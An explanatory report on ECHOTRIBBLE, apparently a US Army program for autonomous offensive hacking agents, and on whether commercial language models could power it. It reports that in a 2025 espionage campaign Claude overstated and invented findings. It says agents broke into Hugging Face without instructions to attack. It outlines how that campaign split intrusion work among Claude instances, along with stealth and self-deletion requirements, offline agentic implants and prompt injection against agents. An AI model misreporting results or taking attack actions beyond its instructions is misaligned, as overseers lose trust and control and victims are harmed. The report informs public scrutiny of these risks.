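# Commercial AI models and ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's program for autonomous hacking agents

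## What is ECHOTRIBBLE?

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) program to develop software agents that move through computer networks on their own, find targets there and disable them. It became widely known on October 19, 2026, when the news site The Intercept published *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), which described the program based on documents meant for possible contractors. By late October, ARCYBER had picked one company's proposal but had not published the company's name or yet awarded the contract.

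The program drew attention partly because many AI agents use language models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell to anyone, which raises the question of whether a commercial model could end up inside a military hacking tool. Biddle names Anthropic's Claude as an example of the models behind agents in general, but does not say that ECHOTRIBBLE uses it.

### The basic concepts

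A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Further training enables the model to follow instructions, answer questions and write working computer code. By itself, a language model only takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a file or log in to a website unless other software acts on what it writes.

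A developer turns a model into an AI agent by adding that other software. The user gives the agent a goal, and the model proposes a first action, such as running a command or opening a page. The surrounding software, often called a harness or scaffolding, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the goal is met or the agent gives up. Biddle's everyday examples are agents that schedule meetings, make purchases and book tickets. Nobody writes out the steps in advance, so an agent can cope with situations its operators did not foresee, but they also cannot know beforehand exactly what it will do. Biddle writes that agents "often" use large language models. Other kinds of machine learning can fill the same role, so an "agent" in an Army document may not use a large language model.

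An offensive cyber operation enters, disrupts or damages someone else's computer systems without permission, while a defensive operation protects one's own. The two differ mostly in whose system it is and who agreed to the action. They differ much less in the skills involved, since a person who can find a network's weak points can use that knowledge to close them or to get in. Agents have already carried out offensive operations. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025 in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army's research institute at West Point. They argue that the technology is spreading faster than the means of deploying it responsibly.

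ARCYBER, which has led the Army's cyber operations since 2010, defends military systems at home and, largely in secret, hacks military targets. Biddle reports that soldiers at computers, including those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have done most of this hacking so far. The command has talked openly about adopting AI for defense. Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, an article ARCYBER published in June, gives speed as the reason, because a commander whose network has an intruder needs to see the threat and the options at once. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, ARCYBER also has a unit of about ten people, Task Force Lexington, that builds agents and trains each of them for a particular cyber job. Some of this work involves "hunting" inside the Pentagon's own network, where humans still make all the risk decisions,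 the command's head said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. ECHOTRIBBLE, by contrast, is mainly for hacking other people's networks.

### What the Army's partners have published

A surprising amount about the program is public on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a nonprofit hub that connects ARCYBER with companies and universities. According to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center*, the center dates from December 2020 and works with the command under an "Other Transaction Authority" agreement, which lets the Pentagon develop technology outside most of its ordinary purchasing rules. The center's mission includes defending the military's network and "delivering cyberspace effects", the military's term for doing something to a system rather than just watching it.

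CFIC runs ECHOTRIBBLE with ARCYBER's technology office, the Army Cyber Command Technology and Innovation Center (ArCTIC). The two had worked together before. The U.S. Army's *AvengerCon VIII* describes a conference for military hackers that they helped to host in Augusta, Georgia, and Smith (2025) reported on an event they had scheduled for June 2025 to discuss a training environment for cyber troops. ECHOTRIBBLE therefore seems to have gone through a fairly routine channel for finding suppliers. Pearl (2026) makes the same point in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, written for the technology site Gizmodo, noting that anyone could read the program's documents on CFIC's site.

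There the tool is called the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool". C2 is short for command and control, which in military usage means directing one's forces and in computer security means the channel through which an operator directs software on a machine they have broken into. Either sense would fit. "Framework" suggests that the Army wants a system for producing and directing many agents rather than one finished program, which matches Biddle's description of the tool as a platform.

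Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, went through the public records for The Next Web, another technology site, and kept them apart from the leaked material, which she had not seen. Three of the main requirements turn out to be public:

- The tool would move through infrastructure on its own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". This comes from CFIC's summary of an event for vendors in June.
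- It "must operate with minimal human oversight". This is on CFIC's event page.
- It must work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", also from the event page.

The last of these covers very different settings. In a contested system, an opponent is actively resisting. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, and organizations use this isolation to protect their most sensitive computers. A cloud-native system is nearly the opposite, since its owner built it to run on a provider's remote servers. CFIC's wording requires the tool to work in all these settings but does not specify how it would get into an isolated system, where someone might have to carry it in.

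The requirements are also connected, because an agent on an isolated computer has no link to its operator and cannot ask for approval at each step. ARCYBER probably wants some of this independence because of where the tool has to work, and not only for speed or to reduce staff. "Minimal" oversight could mean that an officer approves only the final strike, or that an officer sets the goal and then waits for the result.

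CFIC also posted the slides from the June event, which give the most concrete picture of the tool in use. In the example, the software arrives on a laptop, looks for other devices on the same network and finds an iPad, an Apple desktop computer and a PC running Windows 11. It then makes a copy of itself for each of them. These devices run different operating systems, and a program written for one will not normally run on another, so the tool would have to tailor each copy to its device. All four devices share a network, so the example is an easy case in that respect and does not illustrate the air-gapped setting.

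### What the leaked documents add

Several of the phrases that spread most widely in October, including "minimal human oversight" and the iPad example, had thus been on a public website all along. The leak matters more for what it reveals about the tool's purpose.

ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to a question-and-answer document for vendors that Biddle obtained, though "primarily" allows for some defensive use. CFIC's public wording is less clear. "Threats" is a term defenders use, and a tool that finds and neutralizes threats could be meant for cleaning up one's own network.

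The same document gives the official definition of "neutralizing", which could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". The definition is loose because "could include" introduces examples rather than a limit. The public summary joins the threat and the target with a slash as if they were the same, but this definition distinguishes them. The target appears to be a machine, and the threat something on it. Deleting a hostile program from a computer would fit this wording, and so would disabling the computer itself, whether for an hour or permanently. The quoted words don't mention physical destruction, but disabling a computer that controls physical equipment could have effects well outside the network.

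In a passage that Pearl quotes, Biddle also compares the tool to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. He describes the tool "silently navigating a foreign network" until it reaches the target. The comparison is Biddle's, not the Army's, and it fits only in part. A traditional worm follows fixed rules and spreads wherever they allow, while ARCYBER wants a tool that looks for a particular target and works out how to reach it.

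Stealth is a large part of the design. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarizes Biddle's report that the agents would contact the Army as little as possible and conceal any transmissions they had to make. After finishing the task, they would in effect destroy themselves, ideally without the target noticing. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* gives much the same account and adds that the agents would be modular, meaning that the Army could assemble them from interchangeable parts. Both articles retell Biddle's, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also repeat his paraphrase rather than the Army's own words, so the actual self-deletion requirement may be narrower or broader than "self-destruct" suggests.

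According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Army would be able to give the agents some initial "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack, and the software must be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". This suggests, but does not establish, that people choose the target beforehand and the software chooses the route. How much the agent decides about whom it attacks would depend on how specific the triggers are. It would have little to decide if a trigger named one particular server, but would have to judge which machines match if the trigger described a type of machine.

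The issue is more serious if the agents rarely transmit, because their operators will often learn what happened only afterwards. If the agents then delete themselves, some of the record may be lost. The researchers Biddle interviewed were worried about unintended damage. He asked ARCYBER how it would prevent the software from causing such damage, but the command did not respond to his questions.

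### From the June event to a chosen bid

The public part of the purchase began on June 24, 2026, when CFIC and ArCTIC held an in-person event in Augusta to explain what they wanted. Stanciuc counts 43 attendees from 29 organizations in the event summary. The organizations included Dakota State University, the cloud company Amazon Web Services, the Army's C5ISR center (which develops communications, computing and surveillance technology) and the US Air Force's 305th Cyberspace Operations Squadron.

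The organizations on this list were not necessarily bidders. At least two of those four are military units, which come to such events as advisers or future users. Companies later submitted 65 white papers (short written proposals), more than twice the number of organizations in the room, so either many bidders had stayed away in June or some sent in several papers. Amazon Web Services' attendance shows little more than that the company was interested enough to send someone.

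Five companies then presented their proposals to an assessment team at a virtual event from October 6 to 8, and CFIC and ArCTIC chose one on October 8. According to CFIC's website, all the companies learned the result on October 13, and a statement of work and a contract will follow. The statement of work will set out what the supplier must deliver, which may differ from the requirements ARCYBER published.

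Press reports conflict on how far the program had come. In an article published late on October 19, Pearl described ECHOTRIBBLE as "still in the whitepaper phase" and mentioned the five presentations but not their outcome. The next day, Stanciuc cited CFIC's site in reporting which bid was chosen and when. Stanciuc's account is more specific and probably right. Pearl also at one point named the customer as "Army Central Command", which does not run the program.

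The timetable is harder to understand. According to the June slides, a prototype is due around November 23, about six months after work starts. That would put the start in late May, a month before the vendors met in Augusta. Six months from the choice of a bid on October 8 would be April 2027 at the earliest, and later if work waits for the contract. A company that started on October 8 would have 46 days to meet the November 23 date instead of the planned six months.

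The most likely explanation is that the organizers drew up the schedule expecting to choose a supplier almost immediately, but the selection took all summer and the date slipped. Alternatively, the chosen company may already have had a working product that it only needed to adapt, which would have made a November demonstration plausible. Or "work" may refer to something the Army had begun on its own before June. The published slides do not show which explanation is correct. November 23 comes from a plan that was already behind, so it is not good evidence of when the Army received an autonomous hacking tool.

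That date has now passed. As of early December 2026, news coverage appears to include no company name and no report of a signed contract or prototype, and the choice of October 8 remains the last step on record. This is weak evidence either way, because a contract of this kind could be delayed, or in force but unannounced.

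## Has the Army said it will use Claude or another commercial model?

The Army has not publicly named any language model as part of ECHOTRIBBLE, and no AI company appears to have said that its model is involved. The idea that Claude will power the program seems to come from one sentence about agents in general in Biddle's article. There is decent evidence that the US military wants commercial models for hacking, but none of it shows which model, if any, ECHOTRIBBLE will use.

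### Where the claim about Claude comes from

Biddle mentions Claude while explaining what an agent is, writing that agents use machine learning, "often large language models like Anthropic's Claude", to carry out tasks. The next sentence is about consumers who use agents to book tickets, and the Pentagon's plans come up only in the sentence after that. Claude is a familiar example here, and naming ChatGPT instead would not have changed the meaning.

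Biddle's definition of agents does not show that ECHOTRIBBLE uses Claude. Biddle wrote only that agents "often" use models "like" Claude. A quick reader might still conclude that the program uses Claude, because Biddle writes just before the definition that ECHOTRIBBLE builds on the trend for agents.

Later coverage adds no evidence that the Army has said it will use Claude or another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's long summary of the article doesn't mention a model behind the program. Pearl and Stanciuc both draw on CFIC's public documents, but the passages they use about the requirements, the June event and the selection don't name a model either.

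ARCYBER may have left the choice of model to the bidders, which would explain why the documents don't specify one. It did so in a similar purchase a few months earlier. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center's *AI Effects at the Edge Assessment Event*, a notice from April 2026, asked companies for an AI model that could write simple "modular mission payloads" (interchangeable pieces of software for a mission) on its own and pass them to connected sensors. Bidders had to propose the technical architecture, including the design of the model. The word "commercial" in the notice describes the platform that would hold the model, not the model itself.

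### What the Army and the companies have said

ARCYBER did not answer Biddle's questions. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, spoke about AI agents at an Army conference in Washington on October 12, four days after a bid was chosen, but press accounts of his remarks mention neither ECHOTRIBBLE nor any model. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Eubank said the command uses AI to operate, secure, defend and attack networks. He also said that "all work right now" has a human in the loop, and that a board within the command decides which tasks agents may later do unsupervised.

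As with ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army did not name the suppliers for Project Griffin, a plan for agents that defend Army networks. At the same conference, the Army's top cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said it had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies, whose names it was due to announce that week, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

The press coverage of October 19 and 20, 2026 appears to include no statement about ECHOTRIBBLE from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Their silence is weak evidence of whether any of them is involved, because a participating company might be bound by secrecy, and any other company would have little reason to comment on a program that nobody had accused it of joining.

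### Signs that the military wants commercial models for hacking

The most direct evidence comes from a spring 2026 Politico report, based partly on a leaked email. In the email, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), announced a new AI task force to staff. US Cyber Command directs cyber operations across the armed services, and ARCYBER is its Army component, so its policies would probably apply to ARCYBER too.

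The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarizes Politico's reporting, says the task force covers both of Rudd's organizations. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. It is to assess how models from Silicon Valley companies could run safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. The immediate reason for the task force was that new models can find security holes faster than the best human hackers. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to selected organizations because of the damage that misuse could do. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* quotes Politico as calling the use of Mythos "something the Pentagon is likely to explore".

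"Weaponize" is Gizmodo's word, and it goes further than the reported assignment, which is to study how to deploy leading models "in all aspects of its missions". Those missions include offensive hacking, but studying how to deploy a model is far from using it as a weapon. The clearest reference to offense comes from Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, who told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential to both defensive and offensive operations. He does not speak for the command. Neither outlet connects the task force to ECHOTRIBBLE.

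Gizmodo reports that Anthropic told Politico it was open to the use of Mythos in offensive operations. If so, Anthropic doesn't object to all military hacking, and Claude can't be ruled out on that ground. But Anthropic has refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons, so it may not be open to their use in ECHOTRIBBLE, which is supposed to be offensive and to run with almost no human oversight.

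Cyber Command officials have said openly that they want to use commercial models. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), published in April, the command's chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, said it intended to use the strongest models available, whoever made them. Novotny's job covers both offensive and defensive operations. The command had money set aside for AI for the first time in 2026, and was spending some of it on trials of commercial products. The same month, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress it was "imperative" to "adopt and integrate frontier AI at speed" for the military's cyber forces. One reason Sutton gave was that adversaries were already doing this. Google had reported in February that hostile groups were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations.

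Novotny also said the command was building systems that let operators swap one model for another, and that it was looking for companies that are "model agnostic". If ARCYBER takes the same approach, ECHOTRIBBLE may not rely on a single model. The supplier could demonstrate a prototype with one model and deliver the tool with another, or let operators choose the model for each mission.

Commercial models have also reached military users through contractors. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury. It accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. The company that won the ECHOTRIBBLE bid could likewise build a commercial model into its product without the Army choosing that model by name.

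The NSA's work with Anthropic is closer to hacking. In June 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) summarized a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the agency to help it use Mythos for intelligence. The report relied on anonymous sources and did not establish whether the NSA was using the model in offensive missions. But it shows that part of the defense department was working with Anthropic on a model known for its hacking ability while the department officially shunned the company.

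Some other signs are too weak to count for much:

- An Army official asked companies in August to help reduce "token costs" for a planned set of defensive agents, DefenseScoop reported. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and companies that sell access to hosted models usually charge by the token. But people who run a model on their own computers also count tokens, because each one takes computing time.
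- On August 31 the Pentagon announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini on its internal AI portal, as described by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. This shows that the department has working relationships with these companies. A general portal for staff is a very different product from a hacking tool.
- Amazon Web Services sent someone to the ECHOTRIBBLE event in June.

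Amazon's attendance is weak evidence that the Army will use Claude. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud, but the cloud also offers many other companies' models, and its main business is renting out computers, which a bidder might want whatever model it used. Large technology companies also go to a lot of Army events, so attending one is not good evidence that a company is supplying a weapon. In April, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all sent executives to a Pentagon exercise on cyber defense in which ARCYBER was a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

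### Earlier contracts for AI-run hacking

Earlier American contracts to automate offensive operations give some idea of who might supply ECHOTRIBBLE. Red Hot Cyber's *Multi-threaded Hacking* (2025) describes Twenty, a startup in Arlington, Virginia, with a US Cyber Command contract worth up to $12.6 million and a Navy research contract worth $240,000. Its investors include In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm founded with the CIA's support. Twenty's website advertises tools that automate slow manual hacking and target many systems at once. Its job advertisements asked for engineers who could manage groups of AI agents, including by using open-source coordination software.

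The same article covers IKE, an older and apparently larger project that Two Six Technologies has worked on for several years and that has received $190 million in funding. IKE can launch an attack on its own when it calculates a high enough chance of success.

Both companies sell hacking systems, in which a language model would be at most one component. A specialist contractor is therefore a more natural supplier for ECHOTRIBBLE than Anthropic or OpenAI, although nothing indicates that Twenty or Two Six Technologies submitted a bid. When the winning company's name comes out, it may not reveal which model its system uses. Red Hot Cyber does not identify the models behind Twenty's tools or IKE, even though the contracts were public.

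The Pentagon also had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by then, worth up to $200 million each. In November 2025, Red Hot Cyber found no information on whether the companies' work would serve offensive missions, but guessed that it likely would, based on their access and on competition with China.

### Reasons to doubt it

The obvious obstacle to using Claude is the supply-chain risk designation that the Pentagon gave Anthropic earlier in 2026. Gizmodo notes that, in theory, it keeps both the Pentagon and its contractors from working with the company. A bidder who built an Army tool around Claude would have taken a large commercial risk when rivals' models were available. The NSA's arrangement shows that exceptions happen, but an intelligence agency negotiating directly with Anthropic is in a much stronger position than a small contractor bidding for work.

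That argument doesn't rule out OpenAI's or Google's models. The supplier could also use an open-weight model, which it could download, modify and run without asking the developer. This would suit a tool that has to work on isolated networks. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command's systems should be ready in case operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". The government has since become warier of such models. Bot Mutiny reported that the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies in October to remove products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The order applies to civilian agencies, so it would not by itself stop ARCYBER from using DeepSeek's models.

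ARCYBER could also want something purpose-built. Eubank said that Task Force Lexington was responsible for "developing the agent, developing the harnesses and training the agents", according to AFCEA. He did not say that it was developing the underlying model, and a team of about ten could not realistically train a frontier model from scratch. It is more likely adapting someone else's model. In its April notice, CFIC asked only for "low-sophistication" payloads, and a contractor might well train or adapt a small model for those. ECHOTRIBBLE sounds more demanding, because the agent has to navigate an unfamiliar network on its own.

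ECHOTRIBBLE will probably use a language model, since most current agents do and Cyber Command's leaders plainly want the technology. It is much less certain whether that will be a hosted commercial model, an open-weight one or a custom one. Claude seems less likely to be chosen than its main American rivals for as long as the designation stands.

### Which document would settle it

The winning company's white paper or proposal may name the model. The company submitted the white paper and then presented its proposal in October, and it would have been hard to explain an AI agent to an assessment team without saying what model it used. CFIC has not published the proposal.

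The statement of work is the upcoming document least certain to identify a model, since it could easily describe the tool's abilities without naming one, as the earlier documents did. The contract would be better evidence if it listed the supplier's subcontractors and software licenses, but the Army might withhold those parts even if it announced the award.

The public's best chance of learning which model the agents use is probably a disclosure by the vendor. Startups like to advertise their partners, and a model developer might confirm or deny a role if reporters could ask about a named contractor. Any such statement would have to specify which model the agent runs on, because a supplier could truthfully say that it "uses Claude" if its engineers wrote some of the code with Claude's help, even if the agent that the Army released into a foreign network ran on a different model.

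## Could a frontier language model power a tool like this?

Whether a frontier model could power ECHOTRIBBLE depends mostly on where the model runs. The model could help engineers write the tool before a mission, and it could probably direct the tool from a server while the tool stayed connected. It could not run on an iPad or an ordinary laptop, because it needs many times more memory than they have. ARCYBER has not published a design, so any account of how a model would fit in is an inference from the stated requirements. There is much better evidence on how well models can hack.

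### Where the model could run

In the least demanding arrangement, developers use the model to write and test code, but the tool they send out is conventional software with no language model inside. Such a tool can be small, needs no connection and runs on modest devices, so it would suit stealthy work on air-gapped targets. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and came to light in 2010, is a famous precedent. It reached computers with no outside connection and identified its target using rules its developers had written in advance.

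Conventional software falls short on autonomy because it can only handle situations its programmers planned for. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which competing systems found, exploited and patched software flaws with no human help. The systems used older methods of analyzing programs, which worked well within the contest's rules but did not transfer to other kinds of software and networks. A tool built this way might meet ARCYBER's needs on a familiar network but get stuck on an unfamiliar one.

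A model on a remote server could cope with much less familiar surroundings. The software on the target network would serve as the agent's harness, and the model would direct it from the server, which could belong to the model's developer, a cloud company or the Army itself. This arrangement puts a full frontier model in charge during the mission while using very little memory on the target device. But the agent would have to contact the server for every decision, and each exchange would give a defender something to notice. Such frequent contact would be close to the opposite of what the leaked requirements call for. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the agents should report back as little as possible.

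A tool running on an air-gapped target cannot use a hosted model. The model runs on a remote server, so the tool has to send it text over a network and wait for a reply, but the target has no outside connection. Installing the model on the Army's own classified servers would not help, because the target is cut off from those too.

CFIC's phrase "air-gapped" more naturally refers to the places where the tool has to work, and Bot Mutiny's summary also describes the agents reaching targets on air-gapped systems. The phrase could conceivably refer instead to the Army's own isolated networks, where soldiers would operate the tool. In that case, a large model on a military server would be enough.

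Running the model on the target device would let the agent choose its own actions without a connection. This fits the requirements for isolation, stealth and independence better than a remote server does, but the model's size makes it difficult. A supplier could also combine these arrangements, for instance by using a frontier model in development and a small model, or none, in the finished tool.

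### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its parameters in memory. Memory here means the fast working memory that a device uses to run programs, which is much smaller than the storage where it keeps photos and files. The space that the parameters take up is easy to work out:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the parameters to fit into 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model smaller but somewhat reduces its quality.

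| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The iPads that Apple released in 2025 have between 6 and 16 GB of memory. Many laptops have 16 GB, and a few expensive ones have 128 GB. A model with 8 billion parameters, each rounded to 4 bits, needs about 4 GB. It would fit on most of these devices, although on a 6 GB iPad it would take up two thirds of the memory and leave little for anything else. At the same precision, a 70-billion-parameter model would fit only on a laptop with unusually large memory, and a trillion-parameter model would need about 31 times the memory of a 16 GB iPad.

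Companies that sell frontier models rarely publish their parameter counts. The largest open-weight models have a trillion or more, and the leading commercial models are probably at least comparable in size. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each fragment of text, but this mainly reduces computation. The other parameters must still be quickly accessible because the next fragment may use different ones. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the figures in the table are minimums. An agent that reads long lists of files and machines would need considerably more memory.

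A larger model is also harder to hide. Copying 4 GB over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than five minutes, and copying 500 GB takes about 11 hours. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, was less than 4 MB, roughly a thousandth the size of the small model. Running a model continuously would also slow an iPad down, warm it up and drain its battery quickly, which its owner might well notice.

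Anthropic does not offer Claude's parameters for download, so even a small version could not run on a target device unless the company provided a copy. If ECHOTRIBBLE's agents do make their decisions on isolated devices, they are very unlikely to be using Claude to do so.

### The 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude

The best-documented case of a commercial model running a hacking operation is what Dotterrer and colleagues call the first documented autonomous cyber attack. Anthropic describes it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

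The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs for several instances of Claude. The instances mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted through the data they found. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the attackers mainly wrote the software that connected the parts.

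Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials to move further into a network, and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person took 2 to 10 minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and human review took 5 to 20 minutes.

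Dotterrer and colleagues call the attack "fully automated", which is too strong given these approvals. But a few minutes of review for several hours of work could easily count as "minimal human oversight" in the Army's sense. If that is all ARCYBER means by the phrase, a commercial model met the requirement a year before the Army chose a bid.

The campaign is good evidence that a hosted frontier model can run most of an operation against real organizations, but weaker evidence that one could meet ECHOTRIBBLE's harder requirements. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers throughout, and the company banned the accounts once it noticed them. The attackers were also trying to steal information, while the Army wants to disable its targets. Most of the 30 or so organizations seem to have kept the attackers out.

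Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent on an isolated device would have nobody to check its results, so it could wrongly conclude that it had disabled its target and then delete itself.

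Almost all of this comes from Anthropic, which holds the records. The company has an interest in the subject, since it promotes Claude for cyber defense and ends its report by urging security teams to experiment with AI. But it gains little by admitting that foreign spies used Claude and that the model invented results. The broad account is probably right. Outsiders cannot check the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, which depends on what counts as tactical work.

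### How models perform in hacking tests

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, in which frontier models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late fall. Such challenges usually test one skill at a time, while a network attack takes many steps in a sensible order.

Models were still failing at long sequences of steps when Dotterrer and colleagues reviewed the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex had a success rate of zero on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark for multi-stage operations under realistic constraints. In other studies their review cites, agents often stopped after reaching one objective, or spent their time on minor misconfigurations when a critical weakness was nearby. The agents could often exploit a flaw that someone pointed out, but they were much worse at working out which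 flaw to look for. A tool that has to find its own way through a foreign network would need that ability.

Results from the following months are much stronger. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to complete a whole attack. In tests reported in May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could be chance, but both could sustain a long attack some of the time.

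These ranges resemble the example in the Army's June slides. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, much as the tool in the slides starts on a laptop. So a frontier model with a connection to its server could probably already do something like the Army's example. The ranges are much less like the "contested" systems in CFIC's requirements because, as AISI notes, they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts.

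Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. The institute measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this horizon was doubling every 8 months for hacking tasks. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at 80 percent reliability. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a still faster trend.

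The Just Security article is based on a report about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The term covers systems that could, on their own, conduct an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The article projects that such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade, but it extends trends from before Mythos Preview, so they may well come sooner.

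ECHOTRIBBLE may not need anything that capable, because crossing one network to disable one chosen machine is a smaller job than a campaign lasting months. But the Army's tool might have to do that job with a much smaller model and no outside help, and the frontier results provide little evidence about whether it could.

There is less public evidence on the newest models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that the usual tests no longer showed what the best models could do. Federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring these abilities, so ARCYBER may have better results than anyone outside the government. Some of the most striking public evidence from 2026 is accidental. For example, agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though according to Biddle's reporting they had no instructions to attack anything.

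### Open-weight and small models

Open-weight models, the obvious alternative to hosted models, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests in 2025, and the institute's later evaluations found a narrower gap. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag of 6 to 10 months held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April 2026 hacking ability between October 2026 and February 2027.

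The strongest open-weight models, however, tend to be among the largest, so the Army could run them on its own servers but not on an iPad. A supplier would have to choose between a strong model that needs a network connection and a weak one that works offline.

Just Security's article calls the weaker option "agentic implants". These are small models, or just the software around a model, that an attacker installs on a compromised system to make tactical decisions without outside guidance. Google's threat researchers have reportedly seen early versions of such malware in real attacks. The main use the article suggests is espionage. An implant could read files on the spot and send back only the valuable ones, which would reduce the risk of discovery.

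That is close to the stealth and independence ARCYBER seems to want, but sorting documents is easier than finding a route through an unfamiliar network. The article gives no test results for implants, and AISI's published range results are for frontier models. A model of around 8 billion parameters might manage a narrow task its developers had prepared it for, but there is little public evidence that one could replace a frontier model on a long mission.

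### Problems that the tests leave out

A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts has done well in a test, but a military operation may allow only one attempt. Against an alert opponent, a failure can reveal the intrusion and ruin any later try. Dotterrer and colleagues distinguish capability from reliability in this way. They also point out that no current benchmark measures some of the skills a military operation requires, such as weighing the value of a result against the risk that the victim will identify the attacker, or judging when a tool is too valuable to expose. They conclude that fully autonomous operations against sophisticated adversaries will not be possible until agents perform consistently against realistic targets that fight back. Part of their argument relies on a zero score that is now out of date, but AISI's ranges are undefended, so results on them don't show how agents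 would perform against an active opponent.

An agent inside an adversary's network would also be exposed to manipulation, because it would constantly be reading the adversary's files. Language models process instructions and ordinary text in the same way, so someone who controls the text a model reads can sometimes take over its behavior, an attack known as prompt injection. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose attacks got past 12 recently published defenses with success rates above 90 percent. A defender who expected such agents could leave misleading text for them to find, and an agent with no link to its operators could not ask them whether a strange instruction was genuine. Conventional software without a language model would not have this weakness.

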